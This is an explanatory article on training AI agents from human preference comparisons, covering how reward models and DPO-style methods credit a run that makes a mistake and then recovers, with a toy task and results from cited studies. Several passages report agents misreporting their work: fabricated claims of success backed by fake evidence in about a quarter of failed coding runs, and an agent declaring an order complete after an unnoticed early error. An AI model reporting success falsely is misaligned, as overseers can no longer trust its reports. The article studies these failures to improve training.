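# Learning rewards from human preferences when an agent makes mistakes and recovers

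## Background: judging an attempt that goes wrong and then comes right

Learning rewards from human preferences is a way to train AI systems for tasks whose goal is hard to write as a formula. People compare two pieces of behaviour and choose the one they prefer. Engineers then use those choices to train a reward model, a neural network that gives higher scores to the kind of behaviour people chose, and train the AI system to earn high scores. Researchers developed the method on short examples, such as a clip of a simulated robot or a single chatbot answer. An agent, which is an AI system that works on a task over many steps and reads the results of its actions, produces longer and messier behaviour. A good run may include a mistake that the agent later notices and fixes. It is not obvious what score such a run deserves, or whether a reward model will give it that score.

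### How comparisons become a reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and shifts towards behaviour with a higher return, the sum of the rewards over a run. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that research environments usually come with a defined reward, while in many real applications the reward is missing or difficult to specify. A badly written reward can lead to reward hacking, where the agent scores well by doing something nobody wanted.

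Comparisons get round the writing problem, but something has to turn choices into scores. The usual device is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle. To fit the model, take each preference pair, call the preferred response w and the rejected one l, and adjust the network to reduce

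loss = −log σ(r(w) − r(l)),

averaged over all the pairs. If the network already puts the preferred response ahead by 2, the pair contributes a loss of 0.13. If it has the rejected response ahead by 2, the loss is 2.13 and the push on the scores is about seven times as strong. Only the difference enters the formula, so the scores have no natural zero, and a score of 5 means nothing by itself.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017) applied the rule to clips of one to two seconds from simulated robots and Atari games, and scored each clip by summing the predicted rewards of its steps. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) applied it to whole responses from a language model. The labellers agreed with one another on these responses about 73% of the time.

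The standard training pipeline has three stages. A language model first learns to imitate demonstrations that people wrote. Labellers then rank several of its responses to each prompt, and those rankings, broken into pairs, train the reward model. In the last stage a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model, now called the policy because it is the thing that picks the actions, to maximise

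r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ).

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy in training and π₀ the imitation model from the first stage. The second term penalises the policy for drifting away from π₀, and β sets the size of the penalty. This limits how much the policy can exploit responses that the reward model scores too highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

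Each episode in this pipeline consists of one prompt, one response and one score. Ouyang and colleagues call this a bandit environment, meaning that each episode ends after a single choice and the model's response doesn't affect which prompt comes next.

### When the thing judged is a trajectory

Almost everything an agent does during a run changes what it sees next. The judge, whether a person or a model standing in for one, therefore has to assess a trajectory, which is the full record of one attempt, with observations, actions and results in order. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents pairs of trajectories from tool-using agents, each between 2 and 64 turns long and including the tools' outputs. Earlier tests of reward models mostly covered a final response or a single tool call, and could miss a fluent answer that contradicted what the tool returned.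 The final answer is only part of the evidence about a run, and it is sometimes misleading.

A single label also has to cover many more steps. "This run was better" applies equally to the step that broke the spreadsheet and the step that fixed it. The label doesn't show which steps made the run better or worse, and working that out is the problem of credit assignment.

This matters because most successful runs include mistakes. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 runs of coding agents on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks in which automatic tests check the final state of the machine. The paper uses "error" for a problematic step and "failure" for the final outcome. Of the 610 successful runs, 71% had recovered from at least one error, so a collection of successful runs from agents like these would consist mostly of recoveries. The agents ran on models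 from 2025. Newer ones may make fewer errors per step, but they also face longer tasks. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the typical task in OSWorld, a well-known computer-use benchmark, has gone from about 30 tool calls to more than 300 in its new version.

An error state is an agent's situation just after a mistake that can still be repaired. To study error states experimentally, Hu and colleagues look for the root cause of a failed run, which is the earliest action that the agent never undid and without which the task was still solvable. Because their desktop environment is deterministic, they can replay the run up to that action, or up to 25 steps past it, and have an agent continue from there. They don't count a slip that the agent reversed as a root cause, which seems right because the slip took time but didn't make the task fail.

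Recovery means the actions that take an agent from an error state back to a state where it can complete the task. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more strictly, for an agent's return to a particular earlier state that was still intact. The paper distinguishes this from reflection, where the agent continues from the erroneous state with a revised plan, and from rollback, where an outside mechanism resets the environment. The wider sense is better for judging attempts. In that sense, an agent that sent a wrong order and then cancelled and replaced it has recovered, even though the shop's records will not return to their earlier state.

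Some recoveries are also better than others. According to Wang and colleagues, an agent recovers well when it detects the setback, diagnoses it and changes something that matters, rather than blindly retrying the same call, giving up early or making up a result.

An agent can have little time to recover from a mistake. In the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues annotated, the median gap between the decisive error and the point after which the agent never got back on course was one step, though in 239 runs it was more than ten. This describes only what those agents did, and a better agent may well have been able to recover from some of the later states.

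### Open loop and closed loop

An agent's ability to recover depends on whether it can observe that something went wrong. In control engineering, an open-loop controller, such as a toaster on a timer, chooses its inputs without measuring the outcome while it acts. *Physical AI* (2026), a review of the concepts, notes that such a controller cannot correct an error that appears only after execution has begun. A closed-loop controller, such as a thermostat, uses what it observes to revise what it does. The review treats the two as ends of a spectrum, and many robots fall between them. These robots predict a sequence of actions, carry out the first part without using new observations, then observe again and predict the next sequence. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that longer stretches without observation limit a robot's ability to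 correct its errors.

For language-model agents, the same distinction depends on what the policy takes as input. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) represents an open-loop policy as π(aₜ | o₀), where every action aₜ depends only on the first observation o₀, and a closed-loop policy as π(aₜ | hₜ), where hₜ is the history of everything seen and done so far. An agent acts in an open loop if it writes out a complete list of tool calls and runs them regardless of the results, and in a closed loop if it reads each result before making the next call.

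"Open loop" also commonly describes a way of testing agents, and confusing the two uses causes problems. In open-loop scoring, which the survey classes under "offline" environments, the tester shows the agent a recorded history, asks for the next action and checks it against the one an expert took. The agent may read every observation along the way, so its policy can be fully reactive, but its choices don't affect what it sees next. If it picks a wrong action at step 2 of a recorded clean run, step 3 still shows the state the expert reached. The agent never faces the error state, so the test can't show whether it would have repaired the error.

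Scores on recordings can be too low or too high. *UItron* (2025), which describes an agent for operating phone apps, reports that the same model consistently does better in live apps than on recordings. It attributes the difference to the agent's chance to recover in a live app, whereas on recordings any failed step fails the task. But an agent that matches the expert on the expert's states may still do badly in states that its own actions lead to. *GUI-Libra* (2026) discusses both problems. Scoring on recordings credits only the demonstrated action, even where others would have worked, and it takes states from the dataset instead of from the agent's own behaviour.

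If a recording includes error states, open-loop scoring can at least test the first step of a repair. This is still a much weaker test than the one Hu and colleagues use. They replay a failed run into a live desktop and let the agent act from there, so it has to continue from whatever state its repair produces.

### Three attempts at one task

A toy task helps separate the issues. The goal is four steps away, each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives +10. The clean attempt, C, goes straight to the goal. Attempt R takes one right step and one wrong step, undoes the wrong one, then takes the remaining three steps. Attempt F starts with the same two steps as R but ignores the mistake, takes two more steps and reports success without having reached the goal.

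| Attempt | Steps | Reaches the goal? | Return | Return if the judge believes the final report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (clean) | 4 | yes | 10 − 4 = 6 | 6 |
| R (recovers) | 6 | yes | 10 − 6 = 4 | 4 |
| F (false report) | 4 | no | 0 − 4 = −4 | 6 |

Attempts like F do happen. Zhao and colleagues found fabricated success, a claim of completion backed by fake evidence, in 26% of their failed runs. The fabrication usually began at or after the point where the run had become unrecoverable. An agent can also report success falsely without fabricating anything, when it misses an early error and builds on it. Hu and colleagues describe a case in which a user asked for his usual order from a restaurant chain. The model Kimi-K3 failed to open the order history at step 3, continued anyway, and reported at step 43 that the job was done.

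Comparing R with F concerns recovery itself, because both attempts contain the same error but differ in what the agent did next. If a reward model's scores equalled the true returns, the Bradley–Terry model would put the probability of preferring R at σ(8), or about 99.97%. However, a reward model can rank this pair correctly without having learned anything about repairs, because R succeeds and F fails, and checking only for success would give the same ranking. A model that favors short runs would rank the pair incorrectly.

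Comparing C with R is instead about how much a detour should count against an attempt. Both attempts succeed and C's return is higher by 2, so judges who follow the returns will choose C about 88% of the time. They are right to prefer C, and a reward model that agrees with them is not undervaluing recovery. But if the training data contain many such pairs and few like R and F, undoing a step will appear almost only in rejected attempts, and a reward model could learn to score the undo itself as bad.

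The same confusion affects tests of agents. A test that begins from the task's normal starting state (a clean start) mostly measures how often the agent produces something like C. From a clean start, Kimi-K3 solved 66.9% of the tasks in one desktop benchmark in at least one of three tries. When Hu and colleagues started it from states in its own failed runs without warning it, it recognised the existing error in only 8% to 18% of cases, depending on how late it took over.

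In a third comparison of R and F, the judge cannot check the result. R's record shows a blunder and its repair, while F's appears to show four clean steps and a success. A judge who believes F's report will credit it with a return of 6, the same as C, and will then prefer F to R about 88% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model fits these labels with no sign that they are mistaken. Training on the resulting scores would push an agent towards leaving its mistakes uncorrected and reporting success.

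A judge would be in that position fairly often if the runs are long. In the 619 failures that Hu and colleagues labelled, the median delay between the root cause and the first explicit sign of it was 17 steps. For 60% of the errors that surfaced at all, the sign came only at the final step. In one of the coding runs in Zhao and colleagues, a command at step 2 to move into the project's folder failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. The agent then built an entire website in the wrong place, and a reader of the log would have seen no sign of a problem until the first error message at step 23.

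An attempt may also look like R, with the old screen restored, and still be broken in ways the screen doesn't show. Bang and colleagues split the state of a computer into what the screen shows and a hidden part, and note that a configuration file can change while the screenshot stays identical. To test a recovery, they replay the remaining steps of a known successful run from the supposedly recovered state and see whether the task still succeeds. Terminal-Bench's automatic tests would expose F in much the same way. But both methods require a reliable check of the outcome, and people use preference labels largely on tasks where no such check exists.

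Researchers differ on what, if anything, the standard method needs to handle runs like R. Some think comparing whole trajectories is enough, because a label that ranks R above F already includes credit for the repair, and many such labels together will show which steps earned it. Others think people judge the decisions in a run rather than its total reward. On this view, a reward model should treat preferences as reflecting regret (how much a segment's decisions reduced the best return still attainable) instead of partial return (the sum of the rewards within the segment). *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) shows that the two accounts agree when comparing complete attempts from the same start in a deterministic world, which is the case for C, R and F. A third view is that every step needs its own score, and *CUARewardBench*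 (2025) already tests reward models on individual steps as well as whole runs. Still others think practice in error states matters more than the reward, since an agent that rarely meets its own mistakes in training has little chance to learn the repair, even if a reward model would score it highly.

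## The view that comparing whole trajectories is enough

The simplest view is that an agent's run is one long response and should get one score. A judge who compares two complete attempts from the same start already accounts for the mistake, the repair and any loss from the detour. In the toy task, the clean run (C) has a return of 6, the recovery (R) has 4 and the false report (F) has −4, so ranking by return puts them in that order, as does ranking by regret. Nobody has to decide what an undo is worth, because its value has to be learned from the totals during training.

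Comparing whole trajectories can be enough, given enough attempts. Suppose half of an agent's runs look like C, a quarter like R and a quarter like F, for an average return of 3. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, subtracts the average return of a group of runs at the same task from each run's return and applies the result to every action in that run. Leaving aside a rescaling step, C gets +3, R gets +1 and F gets −7. The wrong step gets +1 in R and −7 in F, so it averages −3, compared with +3 for the correct step that C took at the same point. Undoing the mistake averages +1, and ignoring it averages −7. The averages are therefore positive for the two right actions and negative for the two wrong ones, although no single run would have been enough to show this.

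Scoring only whole runs makes the training signal noisier. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) calls one score per run simple and robust, but notes that it can be slow to pass credit back to early steps that mattered. *Drowning in Routine* (Pernot and Retault, 2026) defines a turn as routine if the agent's choice there makes no difference to the distribution of returns. The effects of routine turns on the training updates cancel out on average, but they add noise to any one batch. If ρ is the share of turns that do matter, scoring each turn separately improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor that grows as 1/√ρ, provided the turn scores are accurate. In the paper's test environment, a sequence of doors with filler choices in between, this improvement was 17-fold when one turn in 51 mattered, but whole-run scoring needed only about twice as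 many updates as turn-level scoring. When every turn mattered, the two methods needed about the same number. The paper didn't test language-model agents, so it doesn't show what ρ is for a real coding or browsing task.

*RTPO* (2026) raises the more basic objection that a whole-run score is a valid signal about a given turn only if the compared runs were in the same state at that turn. This is right for a single comparison, and the +1 on R's wrong step is an example. The objection doesn't refute the averaging argument, which doesn't rely on single comparisons, but it suggests that the choice of which runs to compare matters a lot, and this is easy to see with preference pairs.

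### What one preference pair does to each action

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) takes the training objective given earlier, the reward minus β times the log-ratio of π to π₀, and solves it for the reward. For a whole trajectory τ on task x, with π* as the best policy, this gives

r(τ) = β log( π*(τ | x) / π₀(τ | x) ) + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is a normalising constant that depends only on the task. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so Z(x) drops out. A trajectory's probability is the product of the agent's action probabilities and the probabilities of the environment's responses. The environment behaves the same way under both policies, so its part drops out of the ratio as well. That leaves a sum over the agent's actions. Let

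ℓₜ = log π(aₜ | hₜ) − log π₀(aₜ | hₜ)

be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of action aₜ after history hₜ. For a preferred trajectory w and a rejected trajectory l, the trajectory-level DPO loss is

loss = −log σ(m), where m = β Σ ℓₜ (over w) − β Σ ℓₜ (over l).

Differentiating the loss shows that each update pushes up the log-probability of every action in the preferred trajectory w and pushes down that of every action in the rejected trajectory l, all with strength β σ(−m). When training starts, π equals π₀, so m is zero and the strength is β/2 for every action. Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, object that every intermediate action gets the same supervision regardless of what it contributed.

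The first comparison is between R and G, an unrelated failure that went wrong in some other way from its first action onward. A judge prefers R, and all six of R's actions go up by the same amount, so this pair encourages the mistake as much as the undo.

Now compare R with F. These two runs have the same history up to and including the mistake, so the same two terms appear on both sides:

m = β [ℓ(right step) + ℓ(wrong step) + ℓ(undo) + ℓ(last three steps)] − β [ℓ(right step) + ℓ(wrong step) + ℓ(F's last two steps)].

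Those terms cancel, so the comparison neither reinforces nor discourages the mistake. It affects only what the agent did afterwards, reinforcing the undo and the steps that completed the task and discouraging F's decision to carry on. This is close to an ideal example for teaching recovery, and it required only one label on two whole runs.

| Action | R preferred to G | R preferred to F | C preferred to R |
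|---|---|---|---|
| Right first step | +β/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong second step | +β/2 | 0 | −β/2 |
| Undoing it | +β/2 | +β/2 | −β/2 |
| R's last three steps | +β/2 each | +β/2 each | −β/2 each |
| F's last two steps | none | −β/2 each | none |

The last column shows a problem, which is that when C beats R, the update lowers the undo along with the mistake. If judges choose with the Bradley–Terry probabilities, a C–R pair lowers the undo by 0.76 of a full push on average, and an R–F pair raises it by almost a full push. So if C–R pairs outnumber R–F pairs by more than about 1.3 to 1, the first updates make the agent less likely to repair its mistake.

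Comparing whole trajectories is enough in the ideal case, but practical training stops long before reaching it. Defenders of the method can point out that the strength β σ(−m) shrinks as the policy comes to fit a pair. With unlimited data and a flexible enough policy, the loss reaches its minimum only when m equals the true difference in return for every pair, which is 2 for C over R and 8 for R over F. The mix of pairs then no longer matters, and the agent favours the clean route. If it makes the mistake anyway, the odds of R's ending over F's ending have risen by a factor of exp(8/β), or about nine million for β = 0.5.

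The cancellation also holds for a reward model that scores each step and adds up the scores, like the one in Christiano and colleagues. For R and F, the first two steps contribute −2 to both totals, and the whole difference of 8 comes from the endings, 6 against −2. The label therefore gives no information about how bad the wrong step was. Adding the C–R comparison doesn't determine this either. Scores of −1 for the mistake and −1 for the undo fit the data, but so do −3 for the mistake, +1 for the undo and 0 in total for F's last two steps. Both versions give C, R and F their correct totals, so an agent that maximises the total will behave the same way under either.

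Many reward models for language give the whole text a single score instead of adding up step scores, so the effect of shared history doesn't cancel exactly when two runs are compared. With either kind of reward model, an algorithm like GRPO then applies the run's score to all its actions, including those in the shared history, and must again rely on averaging.

### Exploration-Based Trajectory Optimization

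Song, Yin and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of this loss on language-model agents in *Trial and Error*. Their method, Exploration-Based Trajectory Optimization (ETO), first trains a model to imitate expert runs. The model then attempts each training task once. If its final reward differs from the expert's, the two runs form a preference pair in which the run with the higher reward is preferred. DPO then trains the model on these pairs. The cycle can repeat with new failures from the improved agent.

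They tested it on WebShop, a simulated shopping site (expert runs average 5 turns); ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments (14 turns); and ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores (10 turns). The table gives the average reward out of 100 for Llama-2-7B-Chat. PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that maximises the task reward directly.

| Test | Imitation only | PPO | ETO |
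|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 63.1 | 64.2 | 67.4 |
| ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | 67.4 | 59.4 | 73.8 |
| ScienceWorld, new variations | 53.0 | 51.7 | 65.0 |
| ALFWorld, familiar tasks | 60.0 | 22.1 | 68.6 |
| ALFWorld, new variations | 67.2 | 29.1 | 72.4 |

The gains are consistent but not all large. On WebShop, the share of fully successful runs rose from 33% to 37.5%, or nine more tasks out of 200. On the new ScienceWorld variations, success rose by 5 points while reward rose by 12. Performance fell after the third round on WebShop and ScienceWorld, and after the first on ALFWorld, where it ended up below plain imitation. Song and colleagues blame the drop on overfitting to a fixed set of expert runs. They also found that pairs built at single steps did worse than whole-run pairs, which at the time supported the simple method.

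None of this shows that the agents learned to recover, and the way the pairs were built makes it unlikely that they learned much about it. The preferred run usually comes from an expert. For ScienceWorld, a search program that generates model solutions produced the expert runs, so they probably contain few mistakes to repair. The rejected run is usually the agent's own, and the loss penalizes every action in it. If the agent made a mistake, fixed it and then failed for some other reason, the loss penalizes the fix too. When the agent and the expert both succeed, Song and colleagues discard the pair. A successful recovery is therefore not penalized when the expert's run is cleaner, but the agent doesn't learn from it either. From the remaining pairs, the agent can learn to avoid errors that the expert doesn't make.

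Song and colleagues acknowledge part of this. Their method assumes that the agent goes wrong from its first action, but they say that if the bad action can be found, an expert's continuation should be collected from there. Pairing an expert's continuation after the agent's mistake with the agent's own continuation would give an R–F pair.

They also tried pairing the agent's own attempts with one another on WebShop, where the preferred attempt could at least include a recovery. Starting from the untrained chat model, this lowered the reward from 17.9 to 12.5. Training first on the agent's successful runs brought the reward to 48.4, and adding the preference pairs then raised it to 51.2. An agent that rarely succeeds seems to produce too few good runs for the comparisons to help.

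### Choosing which runs to compare

Chen and Yuille (2026), in *Agentic-DPO*, reran ETO on newer models as a baseline for their own method. With the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, ETO raised accuracy on a tool-use benchmark from 65.2% under plain imitation to 88.5%, and success on τ-bench retail, where the agent handles requests from a simulated customer, from 20.4% to 32.6%. With the 9-billion-parameter model, ETO's τ-bench success was 20.9%, slightly below imitation's 21.7%, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points over three training runs. Chen and Yuille attribute this to the high variance of learning from full trajectories. Three runs with that much spread can't show whether ETO hurts the larger model on average, but they show that it is unreliable there.

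One remedy is to draw both runs in a pair from the current agent. Truong and colleagues sample several runs per task, score each one by correctness minus up to 0.05 for tool calls and up to 0.05 for length, and pair the best run with the worst. The scoring suits recoveries well because it penalizes a repair much less than a failure. If every step is a tool call, C gets 0.93, R gets 0.90 and F gets −0.07. Pairing only the best and worst runs is less suitable, because it leaves R out when a group contains all three. When a group contains only C and R, R becomes the rejected run just because it was longer.

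Several other methods deliberately create the shared-history case. *BranPO* (2026) generates good and bad continuations from one fixed beginning and shows that the resulting gradient acts only on the continuations, much as in DPO. Reusing the beginning also saves computation. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) samples several continuations from a shared beginning and masks that beginning so that no gradient reaches it. Either method would produce comparisons like R against F if the branching point comes just after a mistake, but would mostly teach the agent to avoid the mistake if the branching point comes before it.

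Existing runs can also supply such pairs. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compares failed and successful runs of the same task to find where they diverge, in some cases by matching the sender and first 50 characters of each message. This produced only 161 pairs, and the final model trained on them for 100 steps, which is far from fully fitting the loss.

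Differences in length cause a subtler problem. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) derives its loss from rewards on individual steps, and the normalising constants then don't cancel when two runs have different lengths. It therefore normalises by length, which gives step t of a T-step run the weight (γᵗ − γᵀ)/(1 − γᵀ), counting from t = 0, with γ a discount factor below 1. Earlier steps get more weight, so with γ = 0.9 the mistake in R has a weight of 0.79 and the undo 0.59. The same mistake has a weight of 0.71 in F, because F is shorter, so the shared history no longer cancels and preferring R to F slightly reinforces the mistake. *SDPO* (2025), written for dialogue agents, criticises this normalisation as a heuristic and instead compares segments of equal length, starting from the erroneous turn.

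*Distill Until Divergence* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that agents can learn to recover from mistakes using a whole-run score. It trained agents on WebShop with GRPO plus written guidance for individual steps. Some variants continued the guidance after the agent's error, while one dropped it and left only the whole-run reward. Agents trained with that variant recovered most often and were least likely to continue down the wrong branch. All the variants gave guidance up to and including the error, so this isn't a test of whole-run scores alone. The reward also came from WebShop's automatic scoring, which is more dependable than a person's preference.

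### How many comparisons it takes

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under standard assumptions, learning from recorded runs with only a total reward for each is no harder than learning from step-by-step rewards, up to a polynomial factor in the number of steps. The number of runs needed for the averaging argument therefore doesn't grow exponentially with their length, which would have made the argument of little use. The data only have to cover the individual states and actions in the new policy's runs, not whole runs like them.

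The proof relies on states that many runs pass through, with many different beginnings leading in and many endings leading out. If the model's errors varied widely among the beginnings, some combinations of beginning and ending would have noticeably wrong totals. A model that fits the totals must therefore have nearly the same error for every beginning, and likewise for every ending. Errors on single steps may still be large if they offset each other, as with the −3 and +1 in the toy task.

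*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) shows that a learner given one total per run needs on the order of H⁴/ε² runs in the worst case to get within ε of the best policy, where H is the number of steps. The known lower bound with step rewards is H³/ε². For a 50-step task, the two differ by a factor of about 50, ignoring constants. Using preferences between runs leaves the dependence on H unchanged, but the constants can be very large. Jia and colleagues' bound for preferences grows exponentially with the range of possible returns. The toy task shows why. Judges would choose F over R about once in 3,000 comparisons, so the labels show that R is much better but give very little information about how much better.

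Polynomial growth depends on the return being a sum. Ren and Xie also consider tasks that succeed only if every step is right. Any learner may then need on the order of 2ᴴ runs, about a million for 20 steps, because almost every run fails and the failures look alike. Tasks with repairable mistakes are less extreme because a run can contain a wrong step and still succeed, which makes whole-run labels more informative.

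How the reward is fitted also matters when the agent gathers new runs during training. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an efficient algorithm for this setting and extends it to preferences, but the algorithm estimates rewards and values together. The usual pipeline is closer to fitting a reward model first and then exploring with it. That approach can trap the agent where it gathers no useful data, and in the worst case no number of samples is enough.

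For language-model agents, the main gap is the definition of a state. Jia and colleagues point out that when the state is the entire text so far, covering states amounts to covering whole trajectories, and their improvement disappears. After the agent undoes its mistake in R, the environment is back where it was after one step of C. But the agent's context still contains the mistake and its reversal, so under the theorem's definition the two runs never share a state again. The agent can apply what it learns from C's last three steps to finishing R only if the network generalises, which the theorem doesn't cover.

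## The view that people judge decisions, not totals

Long runs are tiring to compare, so researchers often show people short segments, as Christiano and colleagues did. A segment's total reward can be misleading because the consequences of an action may arrive after the segment ends. Knox and colleagues illustrate this with two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In one, the car starts safe and drives towards the wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, a crash is likely at the start, but the car escapes with a scrape. The scrape is the only penalty in either clip, so the car that is about to crash has the higher total.

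Knox and colleagues suspect that most readers will prefer the escape, which seems right. They propose that people judge how good the decisions in a segment were, instead of adding up its rewards. The escape is also a recovery, and a reward model that counted only what happens within each segment would rank it below a segment that heads toward disaster but ends before the disaster happens.

### Two formulas for the same choice

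The partial return model is the Bradley–Terry model with the sum of a segment's rewards as its score:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( Σ r over A − Σ r over B ).

The regret model keeps the logistic function and changes the score. Let V(s) be the best return still attainable from state s. In a deterministic environment, the regret of a step from state sₜ to state sₜ₊₁ with reward rₜ is

V(sₜ) − [ rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) ].

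This is the best the agent could have achieved before the step, minus the best it can achieve now, counting the reward it has just received. To get the regret of a whole segment, add up its steps. Every state in the middle appears twice, once with a minus sign as the end of one step and once with a plus sign as the start of the next, so the middle values cancel. For a segment of n steps this leaves

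regret = V(s₀) − [ Σ r + V(sₙ) ],

and the probability of a choice is

P(A preferred to B) = σ( regret(B) − regret(A) ).

Regret therefore includes the partial return, but it also depends on the states where the segment starts and ends. The escaping car starts in a terrible state and ends in a good one, and that improvement far outweighs the scrape.

If two complete attempts begin in the same state, V(s₀) is the same for both, and V(sₙ) is zero because nothing more can happen. Their difference in regret therefore equals their difference in return, so the two models make the same predictions for C, R and F, which have regrets of 0, 2 and 10. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) relies on this when it simulates human judges. It labels complete trajectories by total reward, but not segments, because labels made that way wouldn't match human judgments.

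When outcomes are partly random, the formula above would count bad luck as a bad decision. Knox and colleagues therefore use the expected result of a step. If Q(s, a) is the best return the agent can expect after taking action a in state s, the regret of the step is V(s) − Q(s, a). The action's advantage is the negative of its regret, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). The best action in a state has an advantage of zero, and every worse action has a negative one. Buying a lottery ticket has positive regret even if the ticket wins. Likewise, if an agent blindly repeats a failed call and the server happens to come back, the lucky outcome doesn't lower its regret, which depends on whether retrying had the highest expected return.

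### What a repair is worth

In the toy task, an agent d steps from the goal can still get 10 − d. This gives the regret of each step in R, the attempt that makes a mistake and recovers:

| Step of R | Distance to goal | Reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right step | 4 to 3 | −1 | 6 − (−1 + 7) = 0 |
| Wrong step | 3 to 4 | −1 | 7 − (−1 + 6) = 2 |
| Undo | 4 to 3 | −1 | 6 − (−1 + 7) = 0 |
| Right step | 3 to 2 | −1 | 7 − (−1 + 8) = 0 |
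| Right step | 2 to 1 | −1 | 8 − (−1 + 9) = 0 |
| Last step | 1 to 0 | −1 + 10 | 9 − (9 + 0) = 0 |

Two segments of this run, "right step, wrong step" and "undo, right step", both start four steps from the goal and have a partial return of −2. The partial return model therefore gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. Their regrets are 2 and 0, so under the regret model judges prefer the second segment with probability σ(2), or 0.88.

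Regret includes no bonus for recovery. The mistake adds 2 once, and the repair adds nothing. "Undo, right step" has the same regret as two clean steps towards the goal, so judges who follow regret would be indifferent between them. This seems sensible, because if a repair gained more than the mistake lost, an agent could raise its score by making mistakes and fixing them. (Some step-scoring methods reward progress, and an undo can then get a positive score.) A clumsy repair does add regret, at least 1 for each wasted step. An irreparable mistake adds much more. If the wrong step had made the goal unreachable, and the agent could then stop with no further penalty, the regret of that one step would have been 8.

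Regret also determines the individual step scores, which whole-run totals did not. Under totals, several sets of step scores fitted the comparisons between C, R and F, including one with −3 for the mistake and +1 for the undo. If the scores are advantages, the best action in every state must score 0. R beats F, so the undo is the better of the two responses to the mistake and scores 0. Only the mistake can then explain why C beats R by 2, so it scores −2.

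Comparing the whole of C with the whole of R tends to make the undo less likely along with the mistake. Cutting runs into segments also helps with this problem. If judges compare two clean steps from C with "undo, right step" from R, they choose each segment half the time, so the training updates that make the undo more or less likely cancel out on average. The segments that tend to lose are the ones containing the mistake. This only works if judges consider more than a segment's total reward, because under partial return the segment with the mistake would also be chosen in half its comparisons.

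### What unlimited labels would reveal

Knox and colleagues call a preference model identifiable if infinitely many labels for every possible pair of segments would be enough to recover a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. They prove that the regret model is identifiable. A segment has zero regret, the lowest possible, only if every action in it is optimal. The segments that people rank highest are therefore exactly those made up of optimal actions, and together they show which actions are optimal in each state.

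The partial return model fails this test when judges are perfectly consistent. Suppose a safe action gives 0, while a gamble gives −10 or a prize with equal probability. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is more than 10. Judges who compare totals rank the prize first, the safe result second and the loss last, whether the prize is 9 or 11, so their labels can't be used to tell whether to gamble. Some inconsistency helps, because the frequency of each choice then shows how large the differences are. Judges who follow regret don't need to be inconsistent, because with a prize of 11 they prefer the gamble to the safe action even in the segment where it loses.

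Another failure affects tasks that can end early, and noisy labels don't fix it. If both segments in a pair have the same length, adding a constant to the reward for every step leaves the difference between their totals unchanged, but it can change what the agent should do. Adding 2 per step in the toy task turns each −1 into +1. The agent would then do best by never reaching the goal, and could earn 2 points a round by making a mistake and undoing it forever. Labels based on partial return would be the same with or without the constant, while labels based on regret would differ because the constant changes which actions are optimal.

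Knox and colleagues find a further problem with segments of length one. Most preference data for language models has this form, because people compare single responses. The partial return of a single step is just its immediate reward, so the labels carry no information about the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, even though changing it often changes the best policy. The regret of a single action, however, includes its effect on everything that follows. Just after the mistake in R, for example, the agent could undo it or take another step away from the goal. Both actions have an immediate reward of −1, so the partial return model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. Their regrets are 0 and 2, so the regret model gives the undo an 88% chance. An agent can therefore learn to recover from comparisons of single actions, but only if the people judging them consider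 what each action leads to.

All these proofs assume unlimited data and judges who follow the given model. They show how informative regret-based choices would be, but not whether people choose this way.

### What people chose in the delivery task

Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and taught them to drive a delivery van on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50, while fuel, coins and roadblocks involved smaller amounts. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short segments. After removing people who had misunderstood the task or weren't paying attention, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

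They measured how well each model predicted these choices using the same logarithmic loss that trains reward models. Guessing 50% every time gives a loss of 0.69. The partial return model scored 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, which means the regret model typically gave the option people chose a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for partial return. The regret model is better, but neither comes close to predicting individual choices reliably.

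A more direct test supports the main idea. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to choose the segment that had improved the van's position more. The correlation was about 0.3 or higher and is very unlikely to be due to chance. People evidently paid attention to where the segments started and ended.

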